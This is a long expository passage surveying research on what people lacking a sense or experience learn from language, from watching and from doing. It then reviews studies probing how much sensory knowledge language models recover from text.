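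Shepard and Cooper's results for colour-blind people are more striking. When these participants ranked colour names, they produced the normal circle. When they ranked the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green. They knew that red and green are far apart, although their own eyes told them otherwise, and they presumably learned it from other people. (They could see some colours, which may have helped them to make sense of what they heard about the rest.)

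Marmor thought the early-blind students lacked one part of the meaning of colour words. They knew how the words relate to each other, but if they had suddenly gained sight, they could not have pointed to something red. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, gives the everyday example of a blind person trying to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. Knowing that red is closer to orange than to green doesn't tell him which shirt he is holding, so he needs somebody to tell him or a label he can feel.

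Blind people also know a good deal about seeing. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind four-year-old who understood that people can look without seeing and that ideas have no colour. Like sighted adults, blind adults judge that staring is long and intense, peeking is brief, and a flash is more intense than a glow. Researchers have to ask for such comparisons directly because people's definitions reveal so little of what they know. Bedny (2019) points out that someone describing a zebra is more likely to mention its stripes than its mouth, which is another example of reporting bias, here in the laboratory.

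### Elephants with fur

Most blind people have never touched an elephant, so what they know about its appearance comes largely from language. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with 20 sighted people of similar age and education, and with a second sighted group tested online. Participants ranked animals by size and height, picked the odd one out of three by shape, and said whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur. They also sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles, first by one feature and then by another.

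The blind and sighted groups' average rankings of the animals by size and height were nearly identical. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, as did 19 of the 20 sighted. Individually, blind participants did less well than sighted ones. Their size rankings scored 50% for agreement with the online group's on the researchers' measure, compared with 81% for sighted individuals, and they drew fewer distinctions between similar animals. For instance, only the sighted reliably ranked bears above cows. Pooling 20 people's answers cancels many of their individual mistakes, which is relevant to a model that learns from millions of authors.

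For the sorting task, Kim and colleagues calculated how often people put each pair of animals in the same pile. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The last column shows how consistently sighted people described their piles, from 0 if no two people used the same word to 1 if everyone did.

| Feature | Blind group with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Consistency of sighted descriptions |
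|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed most about animals' shapes and least about their colours, even though the colours were easier to describe. "Black and white" covers pandas, zebras and skunks, while sighted people needed long and varied phrases for shapes. This suggests that blind people don't learn about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, because they would then know most about the features that are easiest to describe.

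Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. The mistakes fit this explanation. Some blind participants said that elephants (30%), rhinos (45%) and hippos (50%) have fur, as one would expect from people reasoning that these are mammals. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. For sharks, inference was more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted participants said skin.

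Colour is hard to infer because an animal's kind is a poor guide to it. Polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. Another possible reason for the poor results on colour is that people seldom mention the colours of familiar animals, even though they easily could. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but counts of colour words in books suggest it. Locke may also have been partly right. He thought a blind man could learn the shape of a statue from a description but not its colour, because he had felt shapes before. A blind person who hears that something is round can draw on round things she has held, but she can connect the word "white" only with other words. Kim and colleagues could not rule out this explanation.

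Blind people may learn facts about colour but make little use of them. An earlier study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, which *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* summarises, found that most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately. They did not use colour when they sorted the same items into groups, which a quiz on colours would not have shown.

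### Why stop signs are red

Knowing an object's colour is different from understanding why it has that colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested both in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. They asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people to name common colours for 54 things. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones.

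The groups agreed much more closely about whether two things of the same kind would share a colour. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs probably would, but not two books. Participants in both groups seemed to understand that a strawberry's colour is natural and a stop sign's colour serves a purpose, while a publisher can print a book cover in any colour.

The next test used invented objects, so participants could not have memorised the answers. They imagined discovering a remote island whose people used objects such as a green gem called an "Enly" that supplied power, or a yellow device called a "Kanpa" that sprayed odourless chemicals around the home. They then judged how likely the next object of the same type was to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers, treating gems like strawberries and judging devices by whether the colour had a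 purpose. On a control question about whether two people would use an object in the same way, participants instead gave high ratings to man-made things and low ratings to natural ones, so they were not simply rating natural things as more alike in every respect.

About half of each group explained the colour of things like stop signs as a matter of convention, and about a quarter mentioned visibility. For natural things, about a third of each group said that's just the colour they are.

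Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), found the same kind of reasoning with a question that few people have ever considered. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various man-made objects have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Individual blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups gave more colours to objects whose makers would want them colourful. One sighted participant explained that the fairy-tale books in the house were colourful. A blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours "grab a kid's attention". (A language model trained only on text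 gave similar but not identical estimates.)

Hauptman and colleagues argue that blind people reason from the maker's intentions. Other researchers think people pick up such knowledge by noticing which words occur together. The made-up objects count against the simplest version of that idea, because nobody had heard the word "Enly" before. But everyone had heard "gem", and a learner good enough at tracking words might extend what people say about gems to the new object. Some facts must also come from plain statements. For example, most blind people agree that school buses are yellow, and nothing about a bus would lead anyone to infer that.

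Either way, the information reached blind people through language. This weakens the Loss premise for facts that have reasons behind them. A learner who understands why things look as they do can infer much that nobody told it. It is most likely to miss arbitrary facts, such as the colour of a banana, which are also the easiest to list.

### Two forms of knowledge in the brain

Sighted and blind people who give the same answer may still store the knowledge differently. The Harvard Gazette (2019) reports that the neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues scanned people's brains while they answered questions about things like rainbows and colours. In people born blind, the responses to "red" appeared in the same areas as the responses to "justice". *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (Young, 2019) explains that sighted people represent the two ideas in different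 regions.

*Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) examined where the brains of blind and sighted people represent the relations between the colours of familiar objects. In both groups, part of the left anterior temporal lobe, near the front of the brain's language regions, represented these relations. In sighted people, visual areas that respond to colour did too. Sighted people therefore seem to know in two ways that strawberries and tomatoes have similar colours, one of which doesn't depend on ever having seen them.

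A scan that locates knowledge can't show how good it is, so it doesn't support the reply critics of AI could make, that a system trained on text has only the poorer of the two. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people differed most in judging the similarity of birds, such as a crow and a dove, even though the blind participants' brains had the usual specialised responses to living things. Caramazza's participants, by contrast, agreed about colours while using different parts of the brain.

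### Seeing a shape for the first time

Locke's friend William Molyneux asked him whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight if he suddenly became able to see. Both men thought he would not. In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2011) tested a version of the question with five children and teenagers in India, soon after surgery gave them useful sight for the first time.

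The researchers gave each patient a shape made of large toy blocks, then asked which of two other shapes matched it. Patients were right 98% of the time when they felt all the shapes and 92% of the time when they saw them all. When they felt the first shape and had to pick out its match by sight, they were right 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some patients took the test again later and did much better, in one case after only five days.

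These patients knew the shapes well by touch and could tell them apart by sight, but at first they could not connect the two. A text-only system given a camera might likewise need a little time to match its words to objects. One objection to the experiment is that newly sighted people may not yet see solid shapes at all, and may have matched the pictures by simpler features such as a corner or an outline. If so, the patients had to learn to see solid shapes before they could connect sight with touch, and the results show less about the connection itself.

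### Other people's hands, other people's pain

Some theories of perception hold that we understand other people's movements by simulating them in our own motor system. On this view, a person who has never had hands should have trouble understanding what other people do with theirs. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. The five participants recognised, predicted and remembered hand and arm actions as well as people with typical arms did.

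There were only five of them, but even one such person is hard to explain if simulation is necessary. They had knowledge about actions, presumably from years of watching. Nobody tested their skill at performing those actions, since they could not perform them. They also moved about, reached for things in other ways and had purposes of their own, which may help a person see what somebody else is trying to do.

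Pain is a harder test, because critics often say that judging it requires having suffered it. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, can burn or break a limb without noticing. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) asked 12 of them to judge other people's pain and compared their answers with those of people who feel pain normally.

When the patients read or heard descriptions of painful situations, they rated the pain much as other people did. They were also about as likely as others to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of accidents in which the victim showed no reaction, they gave lower and more variable ratings, and the clips upset them less. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, but this was not true in the comparison group.

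In research on missing experiences, this is some of the best evidence for the critics, because it shows that lacking an experience can make a factual judgement less accurate. People who have never felt pain underestimate how much an injury hurts when nobody has described it and the victim doesn't wince. The designer of the untried luggage harness is in a similar position. But although the patients were less accurate by other people's standard, they were far from helpless, and the link with empathy suggests that some had found another way to work out the answer.

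Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron (2009), in *Can we share a pain we never felt?*, scanned the brains of patients born unable to feel pain while they looked at pictures of injuries and of faces in pain. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which usually respond to other people's pain, responded normally. This suggests that people can respond emotionally to a kind of suffering they have never experienced. The scans don't show that the patients felt anything like pain, because those regions also respond to many other emotional events.

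### Passing for an expert

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans study people who know a field only by talking with those who work in it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they use "interactional expertise" for the ability to speak a specialty's language fluently without being able to practise it, and "contributory expertise" for expertise that includes the practical ability. A journalist who has covered surgery for twenty years may be able to discuss an operation sensibly with surgeons without being able to perform one.

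Collins and Evans test for this kind of understanding with an imitation game based on Alan Turing's. A judge who has had a particular experience types questions to two hidden people, one who has also had it and one who is pretending, and tries to tell which is which. In one set of games, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges with normal colour vision did no better than guessing at picking them out. Colour-blind people grow up hearing others talk constantly about colours that they themselves can't distinguish. Red-green colour blindness affects around 8% of men of European descent, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*.

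In the comparison games, colour-blind judges usually caught people with normal colour vision who pretended to be colour-blind. Judges with perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it, also caught people who pretended to have it. All the pretenders, including the colour-blind players who succeeded, lacked the experience they claimed to have. Collins and Evans argue that the colour-blind players succeeded because they had spent their lives talking with people who see colour normally, while few people spend much time listening to people who are colour-blind or have perfect pitch talk about what it is like.

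Collins also took the test himself. He had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space produced by events such as colliding black holes, but he could not do their mathematics or build their detectors. In 2006, he and a physicist in the field answered the same seven questions, and nine other researchers in the field read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell which set was the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

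The questions involved no calculation, so the result shows that Collins had the facts and judgement to discuss the field, but not whether he had the skill to work in it. It is evidence against the idea that only practitioners can talk sensibly about a practice. Yet Collins and Evans do not think he could have done it by reading. They think a person has to talk with specialists, who correct his mistakes and show him which papers they take seriously and which they ignore. Journals seldom record that. A language model learns from more writing than Collins could ever read, some of it informal, but it did not take part in the physicists' conversations.

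### What blind people have and a text model lacks

Everyone in these studies had a body, several working senses, and needs such as food and company. A person born blind has touched cups and stairs, felt the sun, and walked into doors. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted* (2025) asked people to convey words by gesture alone. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but just as often for objects they could hold, such as a banana, which they mimed peeling.

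Experience from other senses may carry over to things a person has never perceived. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) note that blind people can draw on touch and internal sensations, and that ratings of how strongly words relate to these senses correlate with the ratings for vision. The brain also develops differently without signals from the eyes. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes evidence that the brain area normally used for sight responds to language in people born blind, which may give them extra capacity for understanding difficult sentences.

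The studies therefore show that people can make up for one missing experience, largely for facts and less well for some judgements about pain. They do not show that anything could make up for missing all of them at once, because being able to do without any one experience does not imply being able to do without every one.

Collins argues that a person needs very little of a body to acquire a language, so long as the community she learns it from has typical bodies. He cites Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and could not use her hands, but other people had read to her all her life, and she talked fluently and intelligently about the world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that Madeleine still had a great deal of body, because she had feelings, people carried her about, and she could tell what was inside her from what was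 outside. Both accepted the facts of the case but disagreed about which ones mattered. No human case could settle the disagreement, because nobody has ever learned a language without a body.

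## What do people learn by doing that they do not learn by reading or watching?

People born without a sense differ from others in many ways, including how their brains develop, so comparing the two groups can't show exactly what the missing experience would have taught. Experimenters can get closer by giving some people a direct experience and similar people a record of it. Even then, the experience and the record usually differ in several ways, and it is often unclear which difference mattered.

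### Gambles on paper and gambles in practice

A parent who looks up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. The doctor may know the same figure, but she has also vaccinated many children and may never have seen a seizure. If she has vaccinated 5,000, there is a 70% chance that none of them had one. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues used this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) to ask whether a rare event affects people's decisions differently when they learn about it from experience rather than by reading.

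Researchers tested 100 students in Haifa. Half read descriptions of two options, such as an 80% chance of 4 points (and otherwise nothing) or 3 points for certain. The other half saw two buttons on a screen. Each press drew one outcome from one of the options, and the students could press as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money. Both groups faced the same options and payments. In this example, the risky option was worth slightly more on average, 3.2 points against 3. Of the students who read the description, 36% chose it, compared with 88% of those who pressed the buttons.

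In another problem, the button-pressers did worse than the readers. Students chose between a 10% chance of 32 points and 3 points for certain. The risky option was again worth 3.2 points on average, and 48% of the readers chose it, compared with 20% of the button-pressers. In both problems, the button-pressers behaved as if the rare outcome hardly mattered. This led them to the better option when the rare outcome was getting nothing, but to the worse one when it was winning 32 points. Psychologists call the difference between the two groups' choices the description-experience gap.

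But the two groups did not have the same information. The typical student drew only seven times from the option with the 32 points, which leaves a 48% chance of never seeing the 32. Of the 25 students, 18 never saw it, so as far as they knew, that option always gave zero points. A student would have to draw from it at least 29 times to bring the chance of missing the 32 below 5%.

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that such sampling error explains the gap, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that people give rare events too little weight even without such error. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found that choices from description and from experience differed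 by 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other risky, but it was much smaller when both were risky, and almost zero on one measure.

Small samples were the largest cause. In 36% of cases, people stopped drawing before seeing every possible outcome. Small samples also exaggerate the difference between two options. The averages people saw typically differed by about 40%, while the true averages in the described problems differed by about 19%.

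But small samples don't seem to be the only cause. Some experimenters have described to one person exactly what another person drew, so that both have the same information. Two such studies found gaps of 4.8 and 10 points. But this method can make the gap look too small. If the first person never drew the 32, the second has to choose between nothing for certain and 3 for certain, and everybody takes the 3. Other experimenters made people draw many more times or arranged the draws to match the true probabilities. Across all the methods of reducing or removing sampling error, the gap averaged 14.8 points and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. Wulff and colleagues also picked out 3,681 trials in which people happened to draw outcomes in nearly the true proportions, and they still found a gap.

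These studies used different gambles, so we can't subtract one average from another to work out what share of the gap comes from experience itself. It is also unclear what causes the remainder. People may give more weight to their latest draws, but of 21 studies that looked for this, ten found it, nine found no effect and two found the opposite.

The written description contained everything there was to know about the gamble, while first-hand experience usually contained less. Experience led people to give rare events less weight, which made some choices better and others worse. So a critic can't use these results to show that records lose facts, at least when somebody has already counted the outcomes.

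### Watching somebody else do it

In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) surveyed 500 people, and 72% picked watching as the most effective form of help for learning a skill, ahead of written or spoken instructions. Kardas and O'Brien suspected that watching can make people more confident without making them better at the skill.

In their first experiment, researchers asked about 1,000 people online to imagine having one attempt at pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes, and to rate their chances from 1 to 7. Those who had watched a five-second video of the trick once gave themselves 3.1 on average, and those who had watched it 20 times gave themselves 3.9. Other participants had either five seconds or a minute with written instructions, and the extra time did not noticeably raise their confidence. In a later experiment, extra viewings also had little effect when the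 researchers cropped out the performer, leaving only the table and the dishes. People seem to gain confidence from following the performer's movements, not merely from seeing the trick succeed many times.

The table gives the average scores from three further experiments in which people attempted the task. In two of them, the same people made the predictions and attempted the task, but in the darts experiment one group made the predictions and another threw the darts.

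| Task | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 viewings | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing one dart (0 to 100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalking (rated from 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls (0 to 100% match) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

People who had watched 20 times expected to do better each time, but they did no better. The small differences in actual performance could easily be due to chance.

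Everyone saw the video at least once, so the experiments measured only the effect of 19 more viewings of the same clip. They don't show that watching teaches nothing, because a learner gets little new information from a copy of a record it already has. Nobody practised, so we also can't tell how much more people would have learned by doing. Kardas and O'Brien tested only the first attempt, and they accept that people who have watched a lot might learn faster once they start to practise.

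Their last experiment comes closer to comparing a record with the thing itself. At a museum in Chicago, 150 visitors watched a video of someone juggling three bowling pins, repeated 20 times, and rated how much they had learned. Some then held the pins for a minute without juggling. Others spent the minute reading the pins' measurements, including their weight of 3.5 pounds, or writing an explanation of how the juggler did it. Those who held the pins lowered their ratings from 3.1 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The other two groups hardly changed theirs.

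After holding a pin for a minute, visitors apparently realized that the video had prepared them less well than they had thought, although they still hadn't learned to juggle. Being told the pins' exact weight, 3.5 pounds, didn't have this effect. Similarly, someone might read "23 kilograms" on a suitcase's tag, offer to carry the suitcase upstairs, and change his mind when he lifts it. The experiment doesn't show whether a good written account of how juggling feels would have worked as well as holding the pins.

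### Learning a force by watching an arm

People can learn some movements from a video without trying them. In *Motor Learning by Observing* (Mattar and Gribble, 2005), participants held the handle of a robot arm and used it to move a cursor to a target. The robot pushed the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved, so reaches that should have been straight became curved. With practice, people learn to push back by the right amount, and their reaches straighten out.

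Before they felt this force, 12 participants watched a video of another person learning to cope with it. Another 12 watched someone learn to cope with a force in the opposite direction, and a third group of 12 rested for the same length of time. All three groups then faced the first force. Initially, the reaches of those who had watched someone deal with that force were 23% less curved than those of the group that rested, while the reaches of those who had watched the opposite force were 18% more curved. Since the second group did worse than the group that rested, the viewers must have learned about a particular force and not just a general trick such as stiffening the arm.

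Recordings from viewers' muscles showed no sign that they were secretly practising during the video. They probably weren't consciously working out a strategy either, because viewers who did mental arithmetic while watching benefited about as much as other viewers. But those who moved their own arms in circles while watching got only about half the benefit. The part of the nervous system that controls a person's own arm therefore seems to help them learn by watching someone else's.

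The kind of video also mattered. Viewers gained no significant benefit when the force in the video changed unpredictably from one reach to the next, so that the person on screen couldn't steadily improve. Brown, Wilson and colleagues found that viewers learn best when they see the other person making mistakes. The videos of darts and tablecloths showed only successful performances, which may help explain why they were so unhelpful. Another reason may be that people watching the reaching videos only had to adjust a skill they already had, while most people who try to moonwalk are learning a new one.

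A video of an arm shows where the hand went but not how hard anything pushed it. Mattar and Gribble point out that to infer the force from the path, a viewer's nervous system must already have a model of how an arm responds to a push. The viewers had presumably acquired that model by using their own arms. A system without one could process the same video and miss most of what people learn from it, unless it learned how arms behave in some other way. So the experiment also gives critics some support, since people could learn from the video only because they brought so much bodily experience to it.

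### Knowing more than one can tell

After the experiment, Mattar and Gribble asked viewers whether the forces they had felt were the same as those in the video. Although their arms had adjusted to the forces in the video, only 14 of 36 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this sort tacit, and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs a curve a quarter as sharp. All cyclists follow this rule, but few know it, and nobody learns to ride by studying it.

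A recording can contain tacit knowledge even if nobody can put that knowledge into words. The person in the video of the robot arm probably couldn't have described the force precisely, and neither could the viewers, yet the viewers learned some of the skill from the video.

Even text can carry knowledge that its writers can't state. English speakers say "a big red suitcase" and not "a red big suitcase", but few of them could give the rule for ordering adjectives. Language models usually get the order right because millions of sentences follow the rule. Riding a bicycle is different, because what people write depends very little on how far they turned the handlebars. So a critic who argues that a skill can't be learned from records because it is tacit also has to show that using the skill leaves no adequate trace in them.

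### Babies and recorded Mandarin

Young babies can hear differences between foreign speech sounds that the adults around them can't, and they lose much of this ability in their first year. Japanese babies, for example, get worse at telling the English sounds "r" and "l" apart between 6 and 12 months, according to the speech scientist Patricia Kuhl in *Is speech learning 'gated' by social brain*. In a study published in 2003, Kuhl and her colleagues tested whether a little contact with a foreign language could reverse the loss.

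Kuhl (2017) describes an experiment in which nine-month-old American babies had 12 sessions of social play in Mandarin, a language they had never heard. A comparison group had the same number of sessions in English. In later tests, the babies who had played in Mandarin could still tell its sounds apart, while the English group showed the usual decline in that ability. In a second experiment, other babies got the same material from the same speakers on DVD or as sound alone, and Kuhl reports that the recordings had no effect.

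The recordings almost certainly carried enough information about the sounds, since a Mandarin speaker would presumably have heard every word on the DVD clearly, but they lacked a person who responded to the baby. A live speaker can wait until the baby is looking, hold up a toy that interests the baby, and answer a babble. These responses might make the baby pay more attention, or help the baby connect the sounds with what the speaker is doing. Comparing live play with a DVD can't separate these explanations, because live play may do both. Kuhl concluded, in a University of Washington statement, that "social interaction is an important component of language learning".

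Babies do learn some things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes a study in which babies of 8 to 10 months became sensitive again to differences between faces of another race after watching videos daily for three weeks. In another, 12-month-olds regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home, while their parents went about their usual routine and avoided drawing attention to the music. But babies who watched a series of commercial baby videos learned the featured words only if a parent joined in. So having someone who responds to them seems to matter when babies learn speech and words, but they don't need it for everything they learn.

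### The kitten in the trolley

*Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (Hoffmann and Patni, 2025) describes a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein in which kittens saw nearly the same things but only some of them could act. Held and Hein raised the kittens in darkness, then put them in a lit arena in pairs. One kitten walked around while the other rode in a trolley that moved whenever the first did. Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens put out a paw to meet a surface, kept away from an apparent drop, and blinked at an approaching object. Only the kittens that had walked around passed these tests.

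The usual interpretation is that an animal has to move itself to learn how to guide its movements by sight. The walking kitten saw the arena wall grow larger as it stepped forward, so it could learn that stepping forward brings walls closer. The carried kitten also saw the wall grow larger, but not because of anything it had done.

The design allows other interpretations. The carried kitten may have stopped looking closely, since nothing it did changed what it saw. It also had less practice in using its legs while it could see. All three tests required a bodily reaction, so it might have seen the drop without having learned what to do with its feet. If it moved its legs in the trolley and the view didn't change to match, it may even have learned, falsely, that its own movements make no difference to what it sees. In that case, the trolley did harm, and a kitten that sat still and watched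 might have done better.

These kittens also had almost no other visual experience. An adult who watches a video about carrying suitcases has spent years learning how walking changes the view, so the result is weak evidence about what such a person can learn from a recording.

### What would hold a machine back?

In these experiments, learners with only a record might do worse because the record lacked information, or because they got no feedback on their own actions, paid too little attention, or hadn't practised. Not all of these problems would affect a machine.

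Missing information would affect any learner. The video of the robot arm didn't show the force, and the carried kitten had no access to the other kitten's motor commands, the signals from its brain to its muscles. Engineers can sometimes solve this by recording more. Hoffmann and Patni compare the carried kitten to a robot that learns from data collected while a person drives it by remote control, but they note that the robot has an advantage because its log can include the motor commands. Ordinary footage of people at work doesn't include them, and there is far more of it than there is robot log data.

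A lack of feedback would also affect a machine, but only partly. Training corrects the network's predictions, but the network doesn't find out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. With a video of the woman on the stairs, the program can check whether the network predicted that she would change hands on the landing. The video doesn't show whether she would have dropped the case if she hadn't. Hoffmann and Patni think that a robot that can't try out actions and see the consequences is bound to learn inefficiently. (How far machines can make up for this by learning passively from other people's actions is a separate question.)

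Poor attention and low motivation would not limit a machine as they may have limited the babies and the kittens. A training program feeds the network every second of a recording whether or not anyone is there to respond, and speech-recognition systems learn from recordings to tell Mandarin sounds apart. A program also doesn't tire of pressing a button after seven draws. The closest equivalent in a machine is training that doesn't reward the network for learning something the record contains, as with the models that matched pictures to captions without learning which animal was on the left. Developers can change what the training rewards without collecting a new kind of record.

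Practice is harder to classify. People need it even after excellent instruction, because muscle control improves gradually. A robot may need it too, since its joints and grip never behave exactly as a general description predicts. But once one robot has practised, engineers can copy its parameters into another robot with the same body, which then starts with the first one's skill. People can't pass on skill this way. The copy may work badly in a robot with different arms or sensors. Hoffmann and Patni similarly warn that skill won't transfer from remote-control data if the driver watches the robot from outside while the robot's camera looks out from its body, because the driver was reacting to things the robot can't see.

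## How much sensory and bodily knowledge do AI models recover from text and pictures?

People born blind still have touch, hearing and hunger, so they can't show what a learner could get from words alone. A language model trained only on text is much closer to such a learner. It has no senses, so whatever it has picked up about colours, tastes or movements came from what people wrote or from how they scored its answers.

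### Colours, notes and tastes in a text model

Researchers first looked at colour. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared how language models represent colour words with CIELAB, a standard colour chart on which distances roughly match the differences people see. They found that the two arrangements partly agree. In 2023, Marjieh and colleagues reported that language models could predict people's sensory judgements in six modalities. The models' answers reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral on which people place musical notes, where notes an octave apart sit close together because they sound alike.

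Both findings are background to *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026), which looks inside several small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. Singh and Chopra gave the models short prompts about colours, musical notes, tastes and emotions, and recorded the lists. For each layer, they then made a table of the distances between the lists for every pair of colours, every pair of notes and so on.

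They compared such a table with human judgements using representational similarity analysis, which checks whether a model and people put the same pairs close together. Suppose people rank the six pairs among red, orange, green and blue from most to least alike, and a model gives the same ranking except that it swaps the fourth and fifth pairs. The rank correlation is then 0.94. Because the method uses only the order of the distances, it can compare a network with a questionnaire, or either with a brain scan.

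For the same reason, the method can't show what red looks like to anyone. A creature that heard every colour as a tone, with the tones arranged in the same circle, would score a perfect 1. The method tests for relations among experiences, which Nagel thought a description might partly convey.

In the models, the colours formed a circle, the notes formed an arc, and the emotions lay roughly where people place them by pleasantness and intensity. The tastes matched the overall human layout but not the finer distances between pairs. These patterns were faint in the first layers, clearest further in, and usually weaker towards the end, although the emotion pattern faded less.

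Some of these results may be easier to achieve than they seem. The colour prompts used computer codes such as #9B081A, which stands for red, green and blue light in the amounts 155, 8 and 26. Similar colours tend to have similar codes, so being able to read the codes helps a model reproduce the colour circle. The prompts for notes gave frequencies in hertz, so a model could reproduce most of the arc by putting the numbers in order. The prompts for tastes and emotions used ordinary words, so those results are better evidence of what the models learned from people's descriptions.

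### A map of the night sky

A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal numbers to test whether they can predict one particular piece of information from those numbers, such as where a star is.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested whether the positions of 188 stars, constellations, galaxies and other objects could be predicted from the internal numbers of seven open models. They put each object's name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the numbers each model produced internally. They reduced these numbers to the eight directions in which they varied most and fitted a formula that turned those eight values into a position on the celestial sphere. To check that the formula had not merely memorised the answers, they predicted each object's position using a formula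 fitted only to the other 187.

In six of the seven models, the best layers gave typical errors of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guessing would give a typical error of 90 degrees, and a constellation typically has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the formula usually pointed to about the right part of the sky. None of the sentences contained coordinates. The models had therefore arranged the objects in a way that reflects where people see them.

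The seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did poorly on this test. Yet when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it for coordinates, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree. So a failed probe doesn't show that a model lacks the information, because the model may store it in a form that the probe can't read or produce it only when asked. Even when a probe finds a map, the model may not use it. The other models also gave much better coordinates when asked than the formula recovered from their internal maps, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich don't know what, if anything, the models use the maps for.

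Astronomers have published the positions of stars in catalogues for centuries, so text preserves this visual knowledge very well. But we can learn little from this example about how models handle things that people rarely write down.

### Telling a model to see or hear

The sky map depended on the wording of the prompt. It almost disappeared from the eight main directions when the sentences were about other matters, such as who first observed the object or what its name means. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) studied this effect deliberately in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*.

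Researchers gave the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to Qwen3, a family of models trained only on text, and the pictures themselves to a vision model trained only on images. For each caption, they found the ten other captions that Qwen3 represented most similarly, and counted how many belonged to pictures that the vision model also represented similarly. The score is the fraction that match, so four out of ten gives 0.4. They did the same with 975 captioned sound clips and a model trained only on sounds.

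Asking the text model to imagine seeing what the caption described moved its representation closer to the vision model's and further from the sound model's. Asking it to imagine hearing the scene had the opposite effect. But this worked only if the model first wrote a continuation of about a hundred words. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" and no instruction, the model wrote about a local delicacy from Thailand, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to imagine seeing the scene, it wrote about fried rice, an omelette and toppings such as shrimp, and the caption's nearest neighbours were other plates of food.

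Wang and colleagues tested whether any sensory words would have had this effect. Rewriting the continuations without sensory words reduced the match, but so did adding ten random visual words to a caption, so the details had to suit the scene. The text model therefore had correct information about how the dish looks but did not use it until instructed to. Larger models gained more from the instruction. Without it, small models tended to treat even captions about sounds as if they described sights.

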